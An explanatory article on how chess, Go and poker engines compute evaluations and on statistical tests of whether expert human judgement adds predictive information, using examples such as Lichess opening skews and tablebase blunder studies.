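# What human experts add to superhuman engine evaluations in chess, Go and poker

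## What does an engine's evaluation measure?

A game engine is a computer program that analyses positions in a game and picks moves. The best-known engines play chess and Go, and the comparable programs in poker are called solvers. They now play better than any person, and players use them to prepare openings, review their own games and follow the games of others. An engine evaluation is a number that shows who stands better in a position, and by how much, if play continues at the engine's level. Chess broadcasts usually show it as a bar beside the board that rises and falls as the evaluation changes.

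The condition at the end of that definition matters because human players do not play at the engine's level, so a number that is right about the position can still be a poor forecast of the game. A human expert might improve the forecast by judging how hard the position is to play, or how a particular opponent tends to go wrong. Testing whether experts do so requires knowing what the engine's number measures.

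### Chess: search, centipawns and win/draw/loss estimates

A chess engine searches through possible continuations and uses a function to score the positions where the search stops. The developers of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, start their explanation of the search with a textbook method called minimax. The program lists one side's moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the last position in each line and then works backwards, assuming that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest.

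White has 20 possible moves in the starting position, and both sides usually have more in the middlegame, so even at millions of positions per second, a complete search would get only eight or ten half-moves deep. Stockfish searches much deeper by discarding branches that look bad, searching doubtful ones less deeply and following forcing moves such as checks more deeply. At a nominal depth of 50, version 15.1 considers on average about 1.5 moves at each half-move. This selective search sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

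Engines used to score the positions at the ends of the branches with rules that programmers wrote by hand, such as a bonus for an active rook. Stockfish removed the last of these rules in version 16.1, in 2024, and now uses only a neural network to score positions. For version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Nothing in this process measures how well people do in such positions.

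Engines report evaluations in pawns or in centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +1.00, or 100 centipawns, once meant that White's advantage was worth about one extra pawn. Neural networks weakened the link between evaluations and material, so Stockfish's developers tied the scale to game results instead. A score of +1.00 now means that White would win half the games if Stockfish played itself from the position with about a minute per player. A score of 0.00 means equal chances and almost certainly a draw. The scale is based on a win/draw/loss model, which converts an evaluation into a probability for each outcome.

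The developers refit this model as the engine changes. A revision of 1 September 2026, which appears in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), used about two million games between Stockfish versions. It raised the displayed evaluation of a position from 78 centipawns to roughly 100 without changing how the engine plays. In the new model, a position at 0.00 with about a quarter of the material gone ends in a draw 98.7% of the time.

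People convert advantages far less reliably than engines do. The chess site Lichess estimates winning chances with a curve that simplifies to 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) per cent. A thread on its forum, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, contrasts this with Stockfish's much steeper curve. At +100, the Lichess formula gives 59%. Stockfish's model gives about half wins and half draws, or 75% of the available points if a draw counts as half. On the Lichess curve, a player needs about 300 centipawns to reach 75%. The comparison is rough because the centipawn shifts between versions. The gap arises because, as Park (2026) points out in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Lichess fitted its curve to players rated around 2300, while Stockfish's model is based on games the engine played against itself. Neither has separate curves for stronger and weaker players.

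Handicap games show how far engines are ahead of people better than ratings do. Stockfish's developers consider a rating on the human scale almost impossible to establish, because someone would first have to draw and win at least a handful of games against it. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a series of online blitz games in which a version of Leela, specially tuned to start without one of its knights, beat Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world rankings, by 14–2. Leela won these fast games despite a handicap that is decisive with best play.

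### Go: win rate and score lead

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of it at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives a fixed number of extra points, called komi. KataGo, a leading open-source engine, reports two main numbers. The win rate is the estimated probability that a side wins. The score lead is how many points that side is ahead, which the KataGo documentation defines as the number of points it would have to lose for the game to be even. A sample analysis in the documentation shows a win rate of 87% and a score lead of 8.2 points.

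In Go, the score lead is meant to show how many points would make the game even, which can differ from the average final margin. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a forum discussion with spook and Spight, KataGo's developer, lightvector, gave an example. Suppose the engine can play a safe move that almost certainly loses by 4 points, or a risky one that loses by 20 on average but occasionally wins. The engine plays to win, so it takes the risk, and its average margin against itself is a loss of 20. But four extra points would make the game even, so the score lead should show a deficit of 4. A player needs that number to see how many points an earlier mistake lost.

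Both numbers are based on the assumption that the two sides are equally strong. KataGo has a setting that adjusts the evaluation for an opponent who searches more or less than the side to move, but an analyst has to turn it on.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked player in the world, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) put the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing while he thought. He resigned the first game after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

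*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports that Shin began the decider 18.5 points ahead, with a win rate of 99%. It also cites Korean press reports that KataGo had previously dominated professionals at this handicap, and that people in the Go world would have counted a single win for Shin as a success. The side with the 99% win rate had therefore usually lost. A second KataGo given two stones would almost certainly win, but professionals are weaker players. Although three games are too few to establish Shin's actual chance of winning, the professionals' earlier record makes 99% very hard to believe.

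### Poker: equilibrium strategies and expected values

Hidden cards change what a poker program has to compute. A player who bet every good hand and checked every bad one would soon become easy to read, so good play requires mixing actions in the right proportions. A solver looks for an equilibrium strategy, which in two-player poker is one that no opponent can beat on average.

Most solvers use a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays both sides repeatedly. At each decision it records how much better each alternative would have done, which is called regret, and in later rounds it chooses actions with higher regret more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy across all rounds approaches an equilibrium. The output is a table showing, for each hand at each decision, how often to fold, call or bet, and the expected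 value of each action in chips. It is approximate, partly because the user normally limits the solver to a few bet sizes.

For example, a poker pot holds 100 chips, and a player bets 100 more on the final round with either an unbeatable hand or nothing. In equilibrium, one such bet in three is a bluff. An opponent who calls with a middling hand therefore wins 200 chips a third of the time and loses 100 two thirds of the time, so calling has an expected value of zero, the same as folding. Against someone who never bluffs, the same call loses 100 chips every time. Always folding to that player is an example of exploitation, which means departing from equilibrium play to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes.

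In January 2017 the poker program Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading specialists at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. Their later program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Its success was empirical, because with three or more players an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. An equilibrium then assures only that no player gains by changing strategy alone. If one opponent errs, the chips may go to a third player, and someone who sticks to the equilibrium can lose. And if each player works out a different equilibrium, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium.

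### The position, the result and the player

An engine's evaluation estimates only the value of a position with best play. People watching a game often also use it to predict how the game between these two players will end, or to judge whether one of them is secretly receiving help.

An engine's evaluation is a very good but imperfect estimate of that value. Endgame puzzles in Go allow a direct check because an exact solver can establish the correct answer, and Husna and Müller (2025) used them to study the limits of KataGo's play. Engines also have blind spots, a few of which people can identify.

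Predicting the result between two people is a different task, and better engines do not by themselves make it easier, because minimax assumes the best reply at every turn. Two chess positions with Black to move can both have an evaluation of 0.00 even though every sensible move draws in the first, while in the second one move draws and the rest lose. If a typical club player finds that one move 60% of the time, and neither side errs afterwards, Black scores on average 0.5 points in the first position and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 in the second. The search returns the same number for both because it uses only the value of the best move and ignores the chance that a person misses it. A position's practical difficulty is the chance that a person of a given strength goes wrong, whatever the value with best play. It can be greater for one side than the other, and Park found that human results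 from level opening positions do favor one side, slightly but repeatably.

Fair-play researchers, who try to detect outside help, also need more than the engine's evaluation. A player who keeps choosing the engine's best moves may be cheating, but almost anyone would play some of those moves, such as recapturing a queen. Matching the engine's move is evidence of cheating only to the extent that an unaided player of the same strength would probably have played something else.

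### Ratings as a starting point

For forecasting results there is an obvious source of information that ignores the board altogether: the players' ratings. The Elo system, which the World Chess Federation has used since 1970, gives player A's expected score against player B as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400)),

where RA and RB are the two ratings. A 2600-rated player who meets a 2400-rated one has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

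Berg stresses in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that an expected score differs from a chance of winning because draws count for half a point. His fitted formula for draws gives about 30% for this pair, so the stronger player wins roughly 61% of games and loses 9%. Berg also checked the Elo formula against about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or more. It held up well, except that having the white pieces was worth about 35 rating points and underdogs did somewhat better than predicted. Online, the relation also varies with the time limit and the players' level, so Park fitted his own curve to Lichess games.

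An engine's evaluation covers only the position and ratings cover only the players, so a sensible forecast uses both. Any further judgement is worth including only if it has added information, which is the amount it improves a forecast that already uses the evaluation and the ratings.

### Engine, human-move model and expert

Such a judgement can also come from a human-move model, a neural network trained on human games to predict what a person of a given rating will play. Maia is the best-known example in chess. KataGo has had one for Go since July 2024, which gives the probability that a player of a chosen rank, from beginner (20 kyu) to top amateur (9 dan), makes each move. This probability was missing from the example of the two level positions. Such a model plays worse than the engine but may still predict human games better.

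The expert is a person, usually a strong player, coach or commentator. Experts can use information that neither the engine nor the human-move model normally receives, such as that a player is tired, has prepared this opening all week or tends to panic when short of time. But much of what they say is like "this is difficult for Black", which a human-move model may already reflect. If a grandmaster's forecast beats the engine's, the reason could be something only the grandmaster knows, or general patterns of human error that a program can learn from several million games. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the expert with the human-move model as well as with the engine.

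## How can one show that a human judgement adds information?

A grandmaster who says that Black's side of a level position is harder to play is making a vague forecast. Researchers can test it by forecasting the same games twice, once from the engine evaluation and the players' ratings, and once from those plus the grandmaster's judgement. If the second forecast is more accurate on games that were not used to build either one, the judgement has added information.

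Statisticians call such forecasts nested, because the baseline is just the fuller forecast with the judgement's weight set to zero. For games without draws, a simple version is

log-odds that White wins = a + b × evaluation + c × rating gap + d × judgement,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of White's chance of winning divided by Black's, and the judgement is +1 for "easier for White" and −1 for "harder". A program chooses the weights that best fit one set of games and then forecasts another set. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, describe the same comparison as a general algorithm. It takes the best result achievable from an AI's prediction together with a human judgement, and subtracts the best result achievable from the AI's prediction alone. They advise cross-validation, which means splitting the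 data into parts and letting each part in turn serve as the unseen one.

The expert has to commit to the judgement before the game ends, and preferably before seeing the engine's evaluation. Otherwise the judgement may reflect hindsight or simply repeat that evaluation.

### Two ways to score a forecast

Counting how often a forecaster picks the winner is too crude for this purpose, because a 54% forecast and a 90% forecast count as the same pick. The Brier score and log loss both use the stated probability. If p is the forecast probability of a White win, and y is 1 when White wins and 0 when White loses, then

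Brier score = (p − y)²

log loss = −ln(probability given to the result that occurred).

Lower is better for both scores. A 70% forecast of a White win has a Brier score of 0.09 and a log loss of 0.36 if White wins, and 0.49 and 1.20 if White loses. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A 99% forecast that turns out wrong has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, while its log loss is 4.6 and grows without limit as the forecast approaches 100%. When a game can also end in a draw, log loss uses the probability given to the actual result, and the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three possible results.

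Both measures are proper, meaning that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. With the Brier score, if White's true chance is q, the expected score of a forecast p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in their review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Researchers should therefore choose the score before they look at the results.

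### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 games ended decisively, and the baseline forecast from the engine evaluation and ratings was 50% for White in each. An expert marked 500 of the positions as easier for White, and White won 270 of those games (54%). The expert marked the other 500 as harder for White, and White won 230 of those (46%).

The baseline has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A forecast of 54% for the first group and 46% for the second has a log loss of

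−0.54 × ln 0.54 − 0.46 × ln 0.46 = 0.690.

The Brier score falls from 0.2500 to 0.2484. The improvement is small mostly because the result of a single game between equal players is so hard to predict. The 8-point gap in expected score between "harder" and "easier" positions would still matter to a player. On the curve that Park fitted to Lichess games, 100 rating points are worth about 10 points of expected score near equality, so the gap would be worth about 80 rating points to White.

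The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance between sets of 1,000 games, is √(2 × 0.54 × 0.46 / 500), or 3.2 percentage points. The gap is therefore about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is decent evidence that the expert knows something. The size of the gap is still very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14 points.

The example also overstates the expert's contribution, because the 54% and 46% come from the same games used to score the forecast. Even if the expert had marked the positions at random, fitting two percentages to 1,000 results would lower the log loss on those results by about 0.001 on average, almost a third of the apparent gain. On new games, the same two percentages would raise the log loss by about 0.001, so the test has to use unseen games.

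### How many games does the test need?

If an expert's marks really separate positions by 8 points, a study needs about 1,200 decisive games for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the gap quadruples the number of games needed, so a 4-point gap takes about 4,900 and a 2-point gap almost 20,000. At a minute per position, an expert would need 20 hours to mark 1,200 positions and more than 300 hours to mark 20,000. A program trained on human games can mark the same positions overnight, so small effects are much easier to establish for programs than for people.

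The choice of statistical test also matters. Suppose the 54% and 46% forecasts were fixed in advance and then scored on 1,000 new games with the same results. The log loss would again fall by 0.0032, but with a standard error of 0.0025, so the improvement would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The evidence would be no weaker, because worthless marks would move the fuller forecast away from 50% for no reason and make its loss about 0.0032 higher than the baseline's. A study that only checks for a clearly lower loss will therefore miss real information more often than one that directly tests the gap between the 54% and 46% results.

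Standard tests also become unreliable when the forecasts are nested and the extra judgement is worthless, because they divide by the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' scores. As the data grow, the two fitted forecasts become almost identical and that variance shrinks towards zero. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) proposes a test that avoids this problem but has somewhat less power to detect real improvements.

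A study can include many games and still have too few for each comparison. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports an experiment in which versions of Stockfish limited to roughly human strength played 10,434 games from 18 opening variations. Each variation had about 290 games at each of two strength settings. After correction for the number of comparisons, only two differences between variations remained statistically significant, and both were larger than 13 percentage points. The interval around one of them ran from 3.7 to 23.6 points. If the true differences were 3 or 4 points, the experiment could not have distinguished an expert who ranked the variations correctly from someone who guessed.

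Positions from the same game are not independent either, since they share one result. If an expert comments on ten positions in each of 100 games, the study has 100 results, not 1,000. Games in Park's study often passed through more than one of the positions he examined, so he checked the precision of his estimates by resampling whole games and whole player accounts.

### Matching cases that look identical to the algorithm

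Another test for added information does not require a forecasting formula. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, look for pairs of cases in which the algorithm's inputs are identical. If the expert's predictions still tend to match the outcomes within those pairs, the expert must be using information beyond those inputs. Formally, the null hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of the expert's prediction, given the algorithm's inputs.

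To run the test, a researcher first finds as many pairs of identical cases as possible, or nearly identical ones if necessary. For each pair, a coin flip decides whether to swap the expert's two predictions. The researcher then calculates the expert's total error after the swaps, and repeats the coin flips and the calculation perhaps 1,000 times. If the expert has no extra information, swapping should help about as often as it hurts. The p-value is roughly the share of repetitions in which the total error is no higher than the error of the expert's actual predictions.

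Alur and colleagues applied this test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors decided whom to admit to hospital, and the algorithm was a standard risk score based on nine facts about the patient. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time, against 60% for a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1. The doctors and the rule caught nearly the same share of the patients who needed care (99% and 98%). But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in only 2. In the other 956, swapping made no difference because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The doctors clearly knew something that the score left out, which may have included whether a patient takes blood thinners.

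The same test works for the 1,000 chess games. The baseline gives every position the same number, so a researcher can pair each "easier" position with a "harder" one. White should win the first game and lose the second in about 146 of the 500 pairs, and do the reverse in about 106. The remaining pairs have the same result in both games and carry no information. A split of 146 to 106 is again about 2.5 standard errors from an even split, so the evidence here is as strong with matching as without it. But with matching, the researcher doesn't have to guess the right formula for combining evaluations, ratings and judgements.

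What a positive result shows depends on which inputs the pairs share. If they share only the evaluation and the ratings, the result shows that the human judgement adds information beyond those numbers, but another program might still supply the same information. Isolating what only the human expert knows also requires matching the pairs on the human-move model's forecast. Matching on the full board is impractical outside the opening, because almost every position is unique.

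In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) group cases that no model in a chosen class can usefully tell apart, even if the cases are not identical. Within each group, they use the expert's prediction to forecast the outcome. They proved that the squared error of this forecast is lower than that of any model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between prediction and outcome, apart from a small approximation term. In the chess example the covariance is 0.02, so the bound is 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016, which equals the fall in the Brier score. Where the covariance is zero, the expert's prediction does not affect the forecast. When diagnosing collapsed lungs from X-rays, human judgement could improve on the algorithm for nearly 30% of patients, although the doctors were not more accurate overall.

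These methods work best when the expert is a spectator, because a player who thinks a position is difficult may slow down or choose a simpler line, and the judgement then changes the result it was supposed to predict.

### Why added information may not produce a better team

People often want to know something more practical, which is whether a person and an engine do better together. That can mean two things. Let L stand for the average loss of the person, the engine or the team on the same task. Then

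augmentation: L(team) < L(person)

complementarity: L(team) < min[L(person), L(engine)].

A human-engine team shows augmentation if it beats the person alone, and complementarity if it beats both the person alone and the engine alone. Augmentation is trivial in chess, since a club player who copies Stockfish's moves achieves it without contributing anything. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) maps 84 groups of recent chess studies and finds that few address complementarity. It also warns that improved human performance does not establish complementarity.

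Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use essentially the same definition of complementarity and note two of its limits. Complementarity can only be established once the correct answers are known, and the definition ignores the size of the gain and the effort spent on it, so a team that spends an hour per move to gain a hundredth of a per cent still meets it.

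In experiments outside games, the two standards give different results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner by an average of 0.35. Results varied a great deal between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any one task. But *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same researchers, found the same pattern in 106 earlier experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

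A team can fall short even when the person has useful information, because it may use that information badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, proved that for squared error, log loss and related measures, the realised gain equals the added information minus a penalty for misusing it. They treat the case of a person who receives an AI's advice. With the roles reversed, the formula is

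L(engine) − L(team) = added information of the judgement − penalty for misuse.

The table below uses the expert from the worked example to show how large the penalty can be. The marks are the same in every row, and only the probability that the team attaches to them changes.

| Forecast for "easier" / "harder" positions | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% (marks ignored) | 0.693 | 0.250 |
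| 54% / 46% (best use of the marks) | 0.690 | 0.248 |
| 58% / 42% | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.746 | 0.274 |

If the team's estimate is 58%, it loses the whole benefit of asking the expert. If the estimate is 70%, which is a reasonable reading of "clearly easier for White", the team does much worse than one that never asked.

Double counting is a common form of misuse. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, where a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. One alarm raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent alarms raise it to 83.1%. But if the doctor is only reacting to the same test result that the AI used, the probability stays at 6.5%. A grandmaster who marks White down for a weak king may likewise be repeating something the engine's evaluation already includes. Byun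 and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found that the relation between the human's errors and the AI's is crucial. If the errors tend to run in opposite directions, some ways of combining the two judgements guarantee an improvement.

Suppose that a team must choose between two answers, that it always accepts an answer on which both partners agree, and that the AI is more accurate than the person. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved that the team then achieves complementarity, meaning it beats both partners, exactly when the person's overrides of the AI are right more often than wrong. In one of their medical examples, radiologists examined knee scans with the help of a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%. The radiologists overrode the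 AI 440 times, correcting 202 errors and introducing 238. The team was right 77% of the time, which was better than the radiologists alone (augmentation) but short of complementarity because the AI alone did better.

Campagner and colleagues found complementarity in three of seven such studies, and in all three the people had been slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the four studies where the AI was stronger, the overrides did more harm than good. Seven studies are too few for a general rule, but chess players face a much stronger partner than any of these doctors did. Whether human-engine teams have still achieved complementarity has to be judged from their games.

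### Other explanations for an apparent gain

An expert can also pass the nested-forecast test because the baseline is poor. If the baseline engine searches only briefly, for example, a grandmaster may notice a threat that the same engine would have found a few seconds later. Park guarded against this by searching to a depth of 28 half-moves, and accepted a position as level only if its evaluation was within 10 centipawns of zero and had stayed reasonably stable over the last three depths recorded. Even then, 267 of his 1,661 positions drifted out of that range when he searched to depth 36, though his main result held without them. A study of expert judgement should check that the judgement still improves the forecast when the engine searches deeper.

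A bad conversion from centipawns to probabilities can do more damage. Suppose that White wins 59% of a set of decisive human games from positions at +100 centipawns, in line with the Lichess curve, while a baseline using Stockfish's engine-based scale predicts 75%. An expert who puts the chance at 59% cuts the log loss from 0.738 to 0.677. This gain is about 19 times as large as the one in the worked example, but a correctly fitted curve would eliminate it. Weakening the engine does not solve the problem. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), an engine limited to a rating of 1500 still converted advantages more reliably than people rated 1500 to 1520. The curve has to be fitted to human games at the relevant level, with evaluations from the same engine version.

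Ratings belong in the baseline, but a study can easily handle them too crudely. If White outrated Black by 40 points on average in the "easier" games and trailed by 40 in the "harder" ones, ratings alone would produce the entire 8-point gap. An expert who knows the players' names could create such a pattern without judging the positions. Park's baseline therefore includes the rating gap, the general rating level and the time limit, and lets the effect of each depend on the others. He estimated it on one group of accounts and applied it unchanged to another.

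The baseline should also include both players' remaining time, unless the study is specifically about the expert's ability to judge time pressure. A commentator who prefers White's position when Black has 20 seconds left may be responding to the clock rather than the board. This hardly affected Park's opening positions, where fewer than one player in 50,000 was down to a tenth of the starting time, but it would matter in any study of middlegames or endgames.

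The hardest problem to remove is that players choose positions they know. Suppose an expert marks a sharp opening line as easier for White, and White does score well in it. The line may be easier to play, or it may attract White players who have studied it at home and catch their opponents unprepared. Either way, the mark adds information because it improves the forecast, but that isn't evidence that the expert can judge difficulty. Park ran into this problem when he looked at thinking times. The side that did better in a position also moved faster than players in comparable neutral positions, which fits home preparation as well as it fits an easier task. Comparing positions only within the same opening family removes part of the effect, but players specialise in narrower lines within a family. A clean answer requires assigning players to positions at random and having them play both sides,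 and Park has pre-registered an experiment of this kind.

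## Do human games follow the engine's number?

If the engine's evaluation included everything about a position that affects the result, human games from level positions would turn out as the players' ratings predict. Park found that the results instead slightly but repeatably favoured one side, using Lichess games from October 2025.

### Level positions with uneven results

Park began with 26.4 million blitz, rapid and classical games between players rated at least 1000. He looked for common positions from the first 20 moves and checked 7,465 of them with a deep Stockfish search. Stockfish evaluated 1,661 as within 10 centipawns of level. These positions came up 16.1 million times, in about 9 million games. Park then checked them with Leela Chess Zero, which also evaluated all but one as close to level.

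For each position, he then calculated a skew:

skew = average of (White's actual score − White's expected score)

Park's baseline gives the expected score from the players' ratings and the time limit, and it includes White's usual small edge from moving first. A skew of +0.02 therefore means that White scores 2 percentage points more than in other level positions between similar players.

Chance alone will produce some skews in any set of games. Park therefore divided the accounts at random into two groups, A and B, and kept only the games in which both players belonged to the same group. This gave him two measurements of each position's skew, with no account contributing to both. He then fitted the line

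skew in group B = slope × skew in group A + error,

after subtracting the average skew of the position's opening family from both measurements. Without this subtraction, the two groups could agree merely because some whole openings are good for White. The replication slope would be about 0 if the skews were chance, and 1 if they carried over in full.

The slope was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.74. If White's results in group A were 3 points better in a position than in the rest of its opening family, they were typically about 2 points better in group B. Park also shuffled group B's skews among the positions of each family 1,000 times, and none produced a slope that high.

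Measurement noise explains why the slope is below 1. Some of group A's large skews are partly luck, and luck doesn't carry over to group B. Park estimated that about 66% of the within-family variation in group A's skews was real. Dividing the slope of 0.69 by 0.66 gives roughly 1.05, so the real part seems to carry over in full. The slope also rises for positions with more games, as it should if noise is the cause.

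| Comparison | Replication slope |
|---|---|
| Group A against group B, all positions | 0.69 |
| The 150 most common positions only | 0.94 |
| October 2025 against June 2026 | 0.90 |
| The same, using only June games between accounts absent from the October data | 1.01 |
| Blitz games only | 0.60 |
| Rapid games only | 0.45 |
| Artificial positions with the same mix of ratings and time limits | 0.05 |

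The June comparison is the strongest evidence, because Park chose the positions and the method before looking at the June games. Its slope is higher than 0.69 mainly because each measurement uses a full month of games rather than one group's share. The slopes for blitz and rapid are lower because their samples are smaller. Classical games made up less than 1% of the data, too few to tell whether the skews also appear in slow chess. Park had no games played over the board.

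### How large are the skews?

The median skew was about 1.8 points in either direction, and some of that is noise. In 566 positions, White did better than expected in both groups, and in 671, Black did. In the other 424, a different side did better in each group.

Skews of this size barely help to predict a single game. A forecaster who knew that a position had a true skew of 1.8 points could reduce the expected squared error by 0.018², or about 0.0003. The expert in the worked example above reduced it by five times as much.

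A few positions had much larger skews. In 71, both groups showed a skew of at least 5 points in the same direction. Five points is about what a 50-point rating advantage is worth. Shuffling the skews within opening families still leaves about 24 such positions on average, partly because some whole openings favour one side. Some of the 71 follow one another in the same line of play, so they represent only 46 separate lines. Four positions had skews above 10 points, but two of these were consecutive positions in the Traxler Counterattack, a sharp opening for Black.

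Some of the 71 positions come from tactical openings such as the Englund Gambit, where one careless move can lose quickly. Others have no apparent tactics. Park's examples include positions from the Giuoco Pianissimo and the Advance Caro-Kann, two standard openings, with skews of 8 to 11 points. A list of known traps would therefore miss some of these positions.

### Does the position cause the skew?

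Park ruled out several simpler explanations for the skews. Small differences in the positions' evaluations explain only about 2% of the variation within opening families, and an 8-centipawn difference goes with only about 0.4 points of skew. The skews also appear among stronger players. Ordering the positions by skew gives moderately similar results for players rated below 1500 and those above 1800, with a correlation of 0.40 despite the noise in both measurements.

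Differences between players may explain some of the pattern. When Park subtracted each account's usual tendency to score above or below expectation, the slope fell from 0.68 to 0.53 in the games he could use for this check. The method itself caused part of the fall, and the slope remained far from zero.

In the positions with large skews, players on the worse side took 67% longer over their next move than players on the favoured side (4.2 seconds against 2.5 on average). They were also more than twice as likely to stop for a long think (12.0% against 5.3%). Most of this relationship remained when Park compared players with their own average speed, so slow players ending up on the worse side doesn't fully explain it.

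An extra second or two is unlikely to decide a game by itself. It may mean the position is harder for that side, but Park did not measure move quality, so it isn't known whether the slower players also made more mistakes. And the favoured side may be moving quickly because it prepared the line at home.

Park does not claim that the position causes the skew, because players choose lines they know. Different move orders can also bring different kinds of players to the same position. Randomly assigning accounts does not remove these effects, since the specialists in a line are spread over both groups. They will probably still be playing it eight months later. Park's slope shows that the skew is stable, but the position, the people who choose it, or both could be causing it.

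### Where do the errors come from?

Games from the opening last for dozens of moves, so it is hard to tell from the result where either player went wrong. Endgames with few pieces are easier to study because computers have solved them, and databases called tablebases give the result with best play for every position with up to six pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2017) uses tablebases to define a blunder without relying on an engine's estimate. A move is a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

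They collected 24.6 million such decisions from three-minute games on the Free Internet Chess Server, where mostly amateurs play, and 880,000 from international tournaments between top players. As a simple measure of difficulty, they defined the blunder potential of a position as

blunder potential = number of legal moves that are blunders / number of legal moves.

In a drawn position with 20 legal moves, of which 15 lose, the blunder potential is 15/20, or 0.75. This is how often someone would blunder by choosing a move at random. People do much better than that, and the researchers found that a simple formula roughly describes how much better. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and β is the blunder potential, then

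chance of a blunder = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was a c of about 15 for the online players and about 100 for the tournament players, which gives these approximate blunder rates:

| Blunder potential | Online players | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 38% | 8% |

All three rows could describe positions that are drawn with best play. A perfect engine would then evaluate them all at 0.00, even though an online player is about six times as likely to blunder in the last row as in the first.

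### Difficulty, skill and time

Anderson and colleagues then compared difficulty with two other possible predictors of blunders, the players' ratings and the time left on the clock. They used 600,000 decisions, half of which were blunders, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
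| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

The fuller measures of difficulty also count the blunders the opponent could make in reply. If a bad move is hard to punish, it may also be hard to recognise as bad.

The difficulty of a position can affect how often players blunder more than a big difference in skill does. Among the online players, those rated 1200 blundered less often than those rated 1800 when the lower-rated players' positions had a blunder potential 0.2 lower, even though an 1800-rated player would almost always beat a 1200-rated one.

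These two facts are compatible because the stronger player's small advantage on each move adds up over a game. Ratings therefore predict the final result well but a single decision only weakly. The share of correct predictions is also a crude score that understates the value of ratings. When Anderson and colleagues held the position fixed, using 25 endgame positions with more than 500 blunders each, ratings alone predicted blunders correctly 62% of the time. The figure was 54% for time alone and 63% for the two together.

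In a few common positions, higher-rated players blundered more often than lower-rated ones. This was still true for moves on which players had spent a reasonable amount of time for such fast games. The players to move had a forced win in these positions and nothing to gain from giving it up. The researchers did not find out why they blundered more often.

Blunder rates were fairly flat when players had more than about 10 seconds left and rose steeply below that, until players of all ratings blundered about 11% of the time. But players also blundered more often on moves they spent longer on, from 4% of moves played almost instantly to more than 8% of those that took over three seconds. This is presumably because players stop to think when they are unsure, and the extra time does not fully make up for the difficulty. That is one reason to take Park's thinking times seriously as a sign of difficulty,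 although the other explanation remains possible.

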